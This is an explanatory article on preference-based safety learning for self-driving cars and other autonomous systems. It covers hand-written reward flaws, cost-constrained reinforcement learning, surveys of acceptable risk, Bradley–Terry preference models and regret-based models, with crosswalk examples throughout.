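# Learning what users count as safe: preference models for autonomous systems

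## Why a system must learn what its users count as safe

Preference-based safety learning methods train autonomous systems, such as cars, robots and software agents, on people's judgements of their behaviour. Engineers show people examples of what a system might do, ask which they prefer or would call safe, and fit a mathematical model to the answers. The system then uses the model to choose its actions. Engineers use these methods because the risk a person will accept depends on circumstances that are hard to specify in advance.

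Take a self-driving car that is nearing a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. The next few seconds could go in at least three ways:

- In trajectory A the car brakes early and stops 6 m short of the crosswalk.
- In trajectory B it brakes late and stops 1 m short.
- In trajectory C it does not stop.

B is harder to judge than C because it breaks no rule. The car gives way, touches nobody and waits until the crossing is clear, but many passengers would still reject it. Pedestrians seem to react similarly. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that participants found late and abrupt braking aggressive and trusted the technology less because of it.

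In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) simulated a hundred approaches to an occupied crosswalk, all of them lawful, and asked eight participants which they preferred in each of fifty pairs. A model of each participant's choices predicted, on average, 91.4% of the answers the researchers had held back. With eight participants this is only a pilot study, but their choices among lawful approaches were clearly not random.

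A *state* describes the situation at one instant, including the car's position and speed, where the pedestrian is, and what the road is like. An *action* is what the system does next, such as pressing the brake with a certain force. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in a run or, as with A, B and C, in a few seconds of one. A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves its policy by trial and error. It receives a number, the *reward*, after every step and adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. A *cost* is a separate number that measures the harm or risk in a trajectory.

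### What hand-written rewards leave out

Someone has to decide what a reinforcement learning system is rewarded for. In driving research, designers pick attributes such as safety, efficiency and comfort and typically combine them in a weighted sum, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). For example, the reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has four parts: a bonus for distance covered along the lane, a bonus for speed, a penalty for straying from the lane's centre, and a final bonus for finishing the route or penalty for crashing or leaving the road.

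Under this reward, B scores higher than A at the crosswalk up to the moment the car stops, because the car gets 5 m further and keeps its speed for longer. C scores higher still, provided the pedestrian jumps clear. The reward has no term for the gap between car and pedestrian, so the closeness that passengers dislike about B does not affect the score. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists missing attributes of this kind among the warning signs of a faulty reward. Its example is a reward that counts progress but leaves out the passenger's experience, which can produce a car that accelerates and jerks its way to the destination.

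The obvious fix, which researchers have tried, is to add the missing term. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, includes a penalty that applies whenever a pedestrian enters a preset buffer around the car. Someone must then choose the width of the buffer. Two metres would separate A from B, but it would also penalise a car that passes a pedestrian in a car park at walking pace, which few people would mind. Someone must also decide how many seconds of delay to accept to avoid a near miss.

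Rewards for reaching the destination create a further problem, because they penalize waiting. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait for as long as the obstacle stayed there, but a policy that loses a little reward for every second without progress may score higher by driving into it. If the policy loses 1 point for each second of waiting and 60 for a collision, crashing scores higher than any wait longer than a minute. A larger collision penalty makes that threshold longer. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that this does not fix the problem, because a penalty that applies only at impact attaches no risk to the actions leading up to it. They added a penalty that grows as the clearance around the car shrinks, and collision rates fell by 21% on average against baseline rewards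 at intersections without signals. Designers still had to choose part of the clearance themselves, using values meant to represent a typical driver.

How much risk does a given reward permit? Knox and colleagues found a neat way to calculate it. Let *G* be the total reward for a trajectory, and compare three of them: a trip that succeeds, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. The reward treats driving and staying parked as equally good when the probability *p* of a successful trip satisfies

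$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

With 10 points for success, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, *p* is one half. Under this reward, any policy that crashes on fewer than half its trips scores higher than staying parked.

Published rewards were not much stricter. Of the nine that Knox and colleagues could test, seven gave the crash a higher score than the parked car. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. These results are five years old, and the newer work on risk penalties responds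 to this weakness, but the basic method of choosing attributes and weights is still in use.

Longer lists of rules can also disagree with human judgment. The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, a common measure of driving software, combines nine checks, including ones for collisions, traffic lights, lane keeping and progress. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, tested it on 1,166 pairs of trajectories. It picked the one a human expert preferred in 41.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. For instance, it penalizes a driver who sensibly edges out of the lane to get round a stopped vehicle. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, asked annotators whether a stretch of driving was reasonable in its context. The same score separated reasonable from unreasonable driving only slightly better than chance, at 57.67 on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect separation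 gets 100.

Both figures overstate how badly rules do in ordinary traffic, because the two teams selected scenes in which human driving had scored poorly. In the study by Song and colleagues, the lead researcher alone also supplied the test answers. Where the choice is simple, a short rule can do well. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) ranks trajectories first by a safety-oriented score, then by the distance left to the target, then by path length. Its ranking matched 84.9% of 146 human votes, with lower agreement in some scenes. Learning from people is therefore worth the effort mainly where the answer depends on context, such as a stop in front of a pedestrian.

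### Reward under a cost limit

In a weighted sum, enough progress can outweigh any finite penalty. Safe reinforcement learning usually avoids this by keeping cost out of the reward and putting a ceiling on it. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, give the standard form of the problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

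Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, and the functions *r* and *c* give the reward and cost of that step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and 𝔼 is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The *cost limit* *d* is the highest average cost a policy may incur and still count as safe. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is at most *d*.

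Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a stop less than 2 m from the crosswalk has a cost of 1, a longer gap has a cost of 0, and *d* is 0.05. A policy that produces B on one approach in twenty and A on the rest just passes, but one that produces B on two approaches in twenty fails, however much time it saves. Because the limit applies to an average, one passenger in twenty still gets the late stop, and someone has to judge whether that is acceptable. Someone also has to judge how much higher the cost of C should be than the cost of B. If C also had a cost of only 1, a policy that drove through the crosswalk on one approach in twenty would pass, so C needs a far higher cost.

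The mathematics takes the cost *c* and its limit *d* as given. Li and colleagues argue that in practice both are often unknown, because discomfort and near misses are hard to quantify and people judge them differently. They propose inferring both from human answers.

### Comparisons, labels and demonstrations

A *comparison* is a person's answer when asked which of two trajectories they prefer. Most passengers who saw A and B would presumably pick A. Researchers commonly turn such answers into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of their difference in *utility*. Utility is the number that a preference model gives a trajectory. Comparisons are easy to give, but Karagulle and colleagues found that even fifty pairs could overwhelm a participant. Comparisons also do not show where the boundary between safe and unsafe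 lies, because someone who prefers A to B may consider both safe, or neither.

A *safety label* is a person's yes-or-no judgement of whether a single trajectory is safe, so it places B on one side of the boundary between safe and unsafe. It does not distinguish a stop at 6 m from a stop at 4 m if both get a yes, which is a good reason to collect comparisons as well, as Li and colleagues do. Sun and colleagues asked annotators a similar question about 33,577 two-second samples, with "reasonable" in place of "safe". The annotators judged 15.3% of the samples to be failures.

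A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person produces to show how a task should be done. For example, a driver takes the wheel and stops at a crosswalk the way she wants the car to stop. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain such demonstrations. Li and colleagues object that expert demonstrations are expensive and slow to collect, and in some settings impossible. A recording of one acceptable stop also doesn't show how bad the alternatives are.

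Results from the car company Waymo illustrate the last point. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked trained raters to score three trajectories for each difficult scene from 0 to 10. Raters took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or poor progress, so a late stop like B could lose points without breaking any law. Xu and colleagues then evaluated 19 driving models by their distance from the recorded drive and by a score based on the raters' judgements. The two measures agreed only mildly. One model was among the closest to the recorded drives but had a rater-based score well below most others.

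### From answers to behaviour

Whatever form the answers take, training follows the same loop. Engineers collect judgements on some trajectories and fit a model to them. They use the model to choose behaviour, either by training a policy or by planning each move ahead, and check what the system does. They then use any behaviour that looks wrong to write the next round of questions.

A car that learned about safety by ordinary trial and error would have to hit a post to learn to avoid posts, as Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. Their method lets the crashes happen in a simulator built from recordings of earlier drives. A person plays in the simulator for a few minutes and may crash as often as they like. The person then compares pairs of short clips from that session and gives a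 reason for each choice, for example that one clip was unsafe. The reward model treats a preference for safety reasons as stronger than an ordinary one. The car then plans its moves using the simulator and the reward model together. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the method with real users, but only on a car-racing game, which is very different from driving on a street with pedestrians.

Some researchers ask users all their questions in a single round to save them time. But a changed policy can produce trajectories nobody has judged, and the cost model's estimates for those are guesses. Li and colleagues compromise by training the cost model on answers collected in advance, then refining it during policy training.

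### Safe, seemingly safe and acceptable on reflection

"Safe" can mean three things in this work. *Measured risk* is how often a behaviour leads to harm and how severe the harm is. *Perceived safety* is how safe a person feels or judges the behaviour to be. *Acceptable risk* is the level and kind of risk that a person would still be willing to have the system take once they had the facts and time to think.

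Measured risk and how safe people feel can easily differ. With excellent sensors and brakes, the late stop in B might carry almost no more measured risk than A and still frighten everyone present. A car that drives smoothly and courteously but fails to detect one pedestrian in ten thousand would feel safe on nearly every ride. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a field study at a crosswalk, gentler braking raised the confidence of both passengers and pedestrians. An interface inside the car also raised passengers' confidence when the car stopped aggressively. Such an interface does not shorten the car's stopping distance, so a developer who optimised for confidence alone could increase it without reducing the danger.

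A preference also doesn't settle what a person would accept on reflection. A passenger who is late for a train may choose B. Karagulle and colleagues mention drivers who prefer to roll slowly past a stop sign, which is illegal, and they hold that an autonomous car should stop anyway. Some of those drivers would probably agree if asked on a calmer day. The pedestrian also has a stake in the answer, as do the cyclists, nearby residents and regulators whom Knox and colleagues list, but few of them will ever compare A with B.

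## What people regard as acceptable risk

People may not want a car to drive the way they do, so watching a driver, though the easiest way to find out how much risk she accepts, may not show how her car should drive. If she routinely stops 1 m short of occupied crosswalks, her car could do the same without anyone having to ask her, but she might want it to stop at a different distance.

### Driving and being driven

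Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had fifteen students drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session the students rode as passengers while an autonomous car performed some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell the students that their own driving was included, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise it.

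Nine of the fifteen students preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks, and overall the preferred styles were more defensive. Depending on the task, 80 to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% had misidentified theirs. When the car replayed one participant's own driving, that participant remarked that it left more room than they would have.

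The study was small and used a simulator that did not move. The statistical test also pooled about sixty choices from the same fifteen people, which makes the result look stronger than it is, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another task, several students had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car, so the average preference was for a more aggressive style than their own. An engineer who copies a user's driving may well copy something the user neither wants nor recognises, though the study does not show that everyone wants a timid car.

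### How safe is safe enough

Knowing which of two driving styles people prefer also doesn't show how much risk they consider too much. Researchers have two main ways to find out. In the *revealed-preference* approach, they use the risks people already live with from older technologies as the standard, assuming that society has struck a reasonable balance with those technologies. In the *expressed-preference* approach, they ask people directly. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, argue that asking is the better method while self-driving cars are still rare.

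Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Each respondent considered either human-driven or self-driving traffic and rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The share of respondents *A* who accept a risk falls as its frequency *f* rises, roughly as

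$$A(f) = a - b\,\ln f,$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the answers. Solving for *f* at *A* = 0.5 gives the risk that half the respondents would accept. With a separate curve for each kind of vehicle, the researchers could divide one acceptable risk by the other. Liu, Wang and Vincent later repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the two countries.

| Deaths per 100,000 people a year | China | South Korea |
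|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to half the respondents, human-driven cars | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| Acceptable to half the respondents, self-driving cars | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Actual traffic deaths | 18.8 | 8.5 |

Respondents in both countries wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Insurance Journal (2018) translated this into a 75 to 80% cut in current traffic deaths, and ASIS International's *risks of the new ride* into three to five deaths per 100,000 drivers instead of 17.4. Both follow Liu, Yang and Xu, who call that level *tolerable*. But the ratio compares the risk respondents said they would accept from self-driving cars with the risk they would accept from human drivers, and they did not accept the current number of deaths from human driving either. Half of the Chinese respondents wanted the risk from self-driving cars to be several hundred times lower than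 the actual death rate, a stricter level that Liu, Yang and Xu call *broadly acceptable*.

South Koreans travel by car at more than eight times the risk that half of them would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent explain that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of cars. The stated figures are therefore hard to use as a risk limit, since applying them literally would rule out nearly all existing traffic. The scenarios also gave death rates with no journey time or fare to weigh against them.

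*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed 1,745 people in the United States. It asked 873 of them how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other 872 the same about a human ride-sharing driver. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving higher wanted a safer car. If most people think they drive far better than average, a car that is slightly safer than average will seem less safe to them than their own driving.

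Shariff and colleagues then tried to correct this belief by telling half of the 1,925 participants in an experiment that most people overrate their own driving. The average self-rating fell from about the 73rd percentile of safety to the 61st, and participants became less demanding about human taxi drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not measurably change. Overall, participants wanted a human driver at about the 68th percentile and a self-driving car at about the 79th, so people's overrating of their own driving cannot fully explain the safety they demand from self-driving cars.

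Whether people accept a risk seems to depend partly on trust. Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was as safe as human drivers are on average. The students accepted the self-driving car's risk less readily, and this difference was associated with lower trust in the car rather than greater fear of it.

Shariff and colleagues treat this reluctance as a harmful bias. They cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that releasing cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over thirty years. But they also note that proving a small safety advantage would take billions of miles of driving. People therefore have good reason to doubt a claim that a new kind of car is 10% safer, and those who demand a fivefold improvement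 may be allowing for that doubt. These surveys do not distinguish bias from reasonable doubt, and all of them were about hypothetical cars.

### Felt danger and measured danger

Someone comparing two trajectories must judge the risk by what the car visibly does, because they have no death rate to consider, as the survey respondents did.

For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), He, Li and colleagues collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people who watched short clips of motorway encounters and rated the most dangerous moment in each. They used the ratings to reconstruct how perceived risk rose and fell during an encounter, then trained a neural network to predict that curve from the vehicles' movements. On encounters kept out of training, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the reconstructed curves. Smaller gaps,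 higher speeds and a greater need to brake all raised the predicted risk. A faulty pedestrian detector changes none of those inputs until the car should already be braking, so a model that learned only from such ratings would miss the fault.

A single rating of the worst moment also doesn't show how long the risk lasted. Two of the clips had nearly the same peak of perceived risk, at 5.4 and 5.1 on a ten-point scale. In one, the car followed another closely throughout, and perceived risk averaged 5.4. In the other, a car ahead braked and the risk then passed, so the average was only 2.8. These averages come from a reconstruction that He and colleagues checked against continuous ratings by 25 people in only one of the four types of encounter, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain.

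Control also affects how much risk people accept. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was driving. Feeling in control can also make people less safe. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), which develops a questionnaire about robots, cites evidence that crash rates rise when new drivers receive skid training, perhaps because the training makes them feel safer than they are. Familiarity may have a similar effect. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of passengers who are nervous at the start of a ride in a self-driving car, soon relax even though the car has become no safer, and then trust it too much.

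Prospect theory, a standard psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people also tend to give small probabilities more weight than their size warrants. An experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, which Shariff and colleagues describe, fits this pattern. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Judged by expected harm alone, that choice makes sense only if harm from the vaccine is at least a hundred times as bad as going unprotected. Koehler and Gershoff attribute the choice to a special dislike of betrayal by something meant to protect people, and the result does not rule out either explanation. A self-driving car marketed as safe could provoke both reactions.

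Better ways to measure perceived risk would help, but they are hard to find. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) warns that people misunderstand questionnaires and want to give respectable answers, but reading passengers' faces did not reveal when they felt unsafe. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) recommends assessing perceived and objective risk together, which at least stops developers from mistaking one for the other.

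### Three limits on the same risk

Even with a trustworthy cost for every outcome, "acceptable" still needs a mathematical definition. Let *C* be the total cost of a trajectory. It varies from one approach to the next because pedestrians and traffic vary. An engineer could limit it in any of these ways:

- **Expected cost:** the average must stay below a cap, 𝔼[*C*] ≤ *d*. This is the cost limit from the standard formula for safe reinforcement learning.
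- **Probability of a bad event:** the chance that the cost reaches some level *h* must stay below a cap, P(*C* ≥ *h*) ≤ δ.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** the average cost of the worst outcomes, say the worst 5%, must stay below a cap *k*.

If α is the share of outcomes that counts as the worst, the formula for the last is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{z}\Big\{z+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

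The minimisation finds the threshold *z* that marks off the worst outcomes, and the second term adds their average excess over it.

Suppose an abrupt stop carries a penalty of 1, a near miss 4, a collision 30 and everything else 0. Three policies each approach an occupied crosswalk 100 times. The jerky policy makes 40 abrupt stops, the close policy has 5 near misses, and the smooth policy drives smoothly 99 times and hits a pedestrian once. These frequencies are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic short.

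| Policy | Expected cost (cap 0.30) | Chance of a cost of 4 or more (cap 2%) | Average of the worst 5% (cap 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerky | 0.40, fails | 0%, passes | 1, passes |
| Close | 0.20, passes | 5%, fails | 4, passes |
| Smooth | 0.30, passes | 1%, passes | 6, fails |

Each policy breaks a different limit. The jerky policy fails on expected cost because its many small annoyances add up. The close policy has the lowest expected cost of the three but produces near misses too often. The smooth policy fails on the average cost of its worst five approaches, which is 6 because the one collision has a cost of 30 and the four uneventful stops add nothing.

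Most people would probably be appalled that the smooth policy passes two of the three tests. Raising the cost of a collision to 1,000 corrects the expected cost and CVaR tests by increasing those values to 10 and 200. The probability test doesn't change, because the chance of a bad event is still 1%, so it needs a separate, much lower cap for collisions. The surveys in China and South Korea are useful here because they asked about property damage, injury and death separately.

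CVaR also depends on an arbitrary choice of how many outcomes count as the worst. If the worst 40 in 100 count instead of the worst 5, the jerky policy scores 1, the smooth policy 0.75 and the close policy 0.5, so the jerky policy now looks worst. If all 100 count, CVaR equals the expected cost.

None of these limits helps if the rare event never appears in the data. A passenger who judged fifty approaches by the smooth policy would have about a 60% chance of seeing no collision, and would presumably rate the car very highly. At realistic collision rates, that chance is close to 100%. Engineers therefore have to estimate the frequency of rare harms from tests and simulation, regardless of what they learn from users about how bad those harms are.

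### Whose acceptance counts

The costs in the table combine everyone's costs. Suppose instead that an abrupt stop bothers only the passenger, and that a collision has a cost of 5 for the passenger, from the shock and the delay, and 25 for the pedestrian. The passenger's expected cost is then 0.40 with the jerky policy and 0.05 with the smooth one, while the pedestrian's is 0 and 0.25, respectively. A model that accurately learned the passenger's costs, and only those, would choose the smooth policy by a wide margin.

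If an autonomous car drives faster because its passenger prefers it, the passenger gets to the station sooner, while a pedestrian gets nothing in return for the extra risk and cannot decline it. Human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians without asking them, but within speed limits and other rules that the public has some say in. This problem is separate from disagreement between users, because the pedestrian is not a user.

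Another reply is that most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so the gains and risks even out. This argument is stronger for an adult who drives to work than for a child who walks to school. It is also a reason to ask people about traffic as a whole. Liu, Wang and Vincent came close to this by asking about deaths in the population, whereas Shariff and colleagues asked what would persuade respondents to ride in a self-driving car themselves.

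People seem to worry more about those outside the car. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality study of how pedestrians respond to external displays on automated vehicles, 82.5% of participants were unconcerned about malfunctions or interference with human-driven vehicles. Only 42% were unconcerned about how automated vehicles interact with pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles, and 30% were concerned.

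One way to respect this is to keep separate accounts, with one cost limit for passengers and another for people outside the car:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{passenger}}]\le d_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{outside}}]\le d_2.$$

Passengers could reasonably choose their own *d*₁, at least for discomfort. They should not be able to raise *d*₂, and a regulator is better suited to set it than a carmaker whose customers are all in the first group.

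### Tesla's "Mad Max" mode

Carmakers already let drivers choose how aggressively a driver-assistance system drives. In October 2025 Tesla added a setting called Mad Max to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes but requires driver supervision. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted by Electrek, Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing Hurry setting. Tesla had added a slower setting, Sloth, shortly before. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that the company promoted Mad Max as ideal for drivers who were running late.

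Drivers soon reported on social media that cars in this mode exceeded the speed limit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information and said that the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle (Shepardson, 2025). In a fuller version of the statement, the agency said this responsibility included obeying traffic laws (Carrier Management, 2025).

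NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Tesla vehicles earlier that month. According to EVXL, it was based on 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Those reports came before Mad Max was available, so they are not evidence about that mode.

The regulator's statement settles who is legally responsible for the driving, but not how much risk the driver may choose for other people. According to Tesla's notes, as quoted by The Autopian, the car sets its speed from "a mix of driver profile, speed limit, and surrounding traffic", which makes the speed limit one consideration among several. If the car is to obey the law, a fixed rule must override a preference for speeding, just as it must override a preference for rolling through stop signs.

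The driving-mode setting is also a crude way to express a preference. It ties speed to lane changes, so a driver cannot ask for brisk lane changes within the speed limit. In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, Magid complains that Tesla removed the option to set a maximum speed. He had avoided Mad Max mode in his own Model 3 and was comfortable with only two of the other four modes.

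*PECAN*, by Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, offers a more flexible control. Users click on a point in a continuous space of styles, from defensive to aggressive, and the car applies that style to braking, overtaking and merging. Participants in the user studies found this easier than conveying a style through examples of behaviour. The passenger's finer control still extends to how close the car comes to everyone else.

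## From pairwise choices to a preference model

Engineers fit a preference model to a passenger's choices in a limited number of comparisons. The model can then score any trajectory, including ones she has never seen, whereas a menu of driving modes offers her a few styles that engineers designed in advance.

### Fitting the model to the answers

A program shows the passenger two short clips, say the early stop A and the late stop B at the crosswalk, and she picks one. The model already has a provisional utility *u* for each clip. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns those utilities into a probability that she picks A:

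$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta u(A)}}{e^{\beta u(A)}+e^{\beta u(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[u(A)-u(B)]}}.$$

The *rationality parameter* β describes how closely her choices follow the utilities. If A has a utility of 2, B has a utility of 0 and β is 1, she picks A 88% of the time. She picks A 50% of the time if β is 0, and 99.8% of the time if β is 3.

A β of 2 with utilities of 1 and 0 also gives 0.88, so researchers cannot distinguish β from the scale of the utilities using the answers alone, and they often fix β at 1. A wide gap between two utilities may then mean that the passenger cares a lot about the difference, or only that she answers consistently.

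Her answer corrects the model through the *cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what she chose:

$$L=-\sum\big[\,y\ln P(A\succ B)+(1-y)\ln\big(1-P(A\succ B)\big)\big].$$

The sum runs over all her comparisons, and *y* is 1 if she picked the first clip and 0 if she picked the second. In the example, picking A adds 0.13 to the loss and picking B adds 2.13. Training adjusts the utilities to minimize the total loss. Each answer changes the gap between the two utilities in proportion to *y* − *P*, so choosing A widens it by 0.12 times the step size and choosing B narrows it by 0.88 times the step size.

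If she judged this pair a hundred times and picked A in 88 of them, the loss would be lowest with a gap of about 2. If she picked A every time, the loss would keep falling however large the gap became. Engineers therefore usually add a penalty for extreme parameter values.

If a passenger finds the clips equally good, *y* is 0.5. Intermediate values can also express how much an answer should count. Kazantzidis and colleagues give an example in which a choice made for safety reasons has a *y* of 1 and an ordinary choice has a *y* of 0.75. Training on the ordinary choice stops widening the gap between the utilities once it reaches about 1.1, where *P* is 0.75, while training on the safety choice continues to widen it.

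The model also needs utilities for trajectories that nobody has compared. Engineers usually estimate these by learning a reward for each step and summing the rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the deep-learning version of this method. Earlier systems mostly computed the reward by combining a few hand-coded measurements. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it directly from the system's observations, while training a policy on those predictions.

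Contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, spending three to five seconds on each answer. With 700 answers per task, results on eight simulated robotics tasks came close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Atari games required 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to specify with a handwritten reward, using about 900 of their own answers, given in less than an hour. Developers later applied the same approach to large language models.

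### Why comparisons leave the zero point open

Suppose someone adds 10 to the utility of both stops, so that A has 12 and B has 10. The gap is still 2 and the model still predicts that the passenger picks A with a probability of 0.88. The same holds for any constant *c*:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[(u(A)+c)-(u(B)+c)]}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[u(A)-u(B)]}}.$$

Adding a constant *c* to every trajectory's utility changes none of the model's predictions, so the loss stays the same. Even an unlimited number of comparisons would fit the original and shifted utilities equally well.

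Comparisons therefore rank behaviours but don't show whether B is acceptable. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero because the data left the position of the scale "underdetermined". A score of zero in their system means average, whether or not the behaviour is safe. Engineers need another kind of answer, such as a safety label, to place the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

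The missing constant can also change what a system does. Reward models usually score each step, so adding *c* to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount and doesn't change the comparison between them. Whole trips differ in length, though. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the system reaches its goal. If every step gains 2, the best policy is never to reach the goal. A car with this reward would keep driving indefinitely, even though the reward model predicts the passenger's choices between equally long clips just as well as before.

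Knox and colleagues found that this ruined performance in their experiments unless they corrected for it. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by making every episode the same length. When a simulated robot fell over, which would normally have ended the episode, they applied a penalty and let the episode continue.

### Summed reward or regret

Adding up the rewards in a clip assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead, and they measure this by *regret*, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available:

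$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the average total reward the best possible policy would collect from state *s* onwards, and *Q*\*(*s*,*a*) is the average total if the system first takes action *a* and then follows the best policy. The best action has zero regret, and every other action has more. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, with negative regret as the utility.

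The two accounts differ on a clip that ends just before a collision. Two clips might start with the car close to an occupied crosswalk, in a state worth 10 points. In one, the car drives on, and the clip ends just before the car hits the pedestrian. In the other, the car brakes hard and stops in time. When actions have predictable results, regret is the value of the starting state minus the sum of the clip's reward and the value of the final state.

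| Clip | Reward in the clip | Value of the final state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 2 | −50 | 58 |
| Brakes hard | −1 | 11 | 0 |

Driving on earns 2 points for progress, and braking loses 1 for the jolt. If people judged by summed reward, they would prefer driving on 95% of the time (with β at 1), because no harm has occurred yet. If they judged by regret, they would almost always prefer braking. Presumably most people can see the collision coming and would choose the braking car. Fitting a summed-reward model to their choices would then attribute those choices to something visible in the clip, such as speed or closeness, and the model may penalise these even where they are harmless.

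The two accounts also treat luck differently. If the car drives through the crosswalk and the pedestrian jumps clear, the summed reward is high, but the regret still reflects what would have happened on average. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either measure, depending on how researchers train them and what they see on the screen.

The difference matters a great deal for learning acceptable risk. Knox and colleagues compare a safe option worth 0 with an even gamble that either wins some amount or loses 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. But someone who judges single outcomes and never makes a mistake will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the win is 9 or 11. An engineer therefore can't tell from her answers whether she thinks the risk is worth taking. If she sometimes wavers, how often she reverses her answers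 gives some indication of the sizes of the win and the loss. If she judges by regret, her answers change as soon as the win passes 10. Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited answers based on regret, an engineer can always recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

In an experiment on how people actually judge, online workers learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, earning money for reaching the destination and losing it for hitting a sheep. Fifty workers then gave 1,812 usable preferences between clips. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin toss. In terms of probability, the regret model gave a typical answer a 57% chance and the summed-reward model gave it 54%, so the regret model did better, but neither predicted individual answers well.

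When the training set was small, policies trained with the regret model were also near the optimum more often than those trained with the summed-reward model. With enough preferences, policies from both models reached the optimum. The comparison favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected extra preferences just to improve its results. Without those preferences, the summed-reward model produced a policy that did worse than choosing moves at random.

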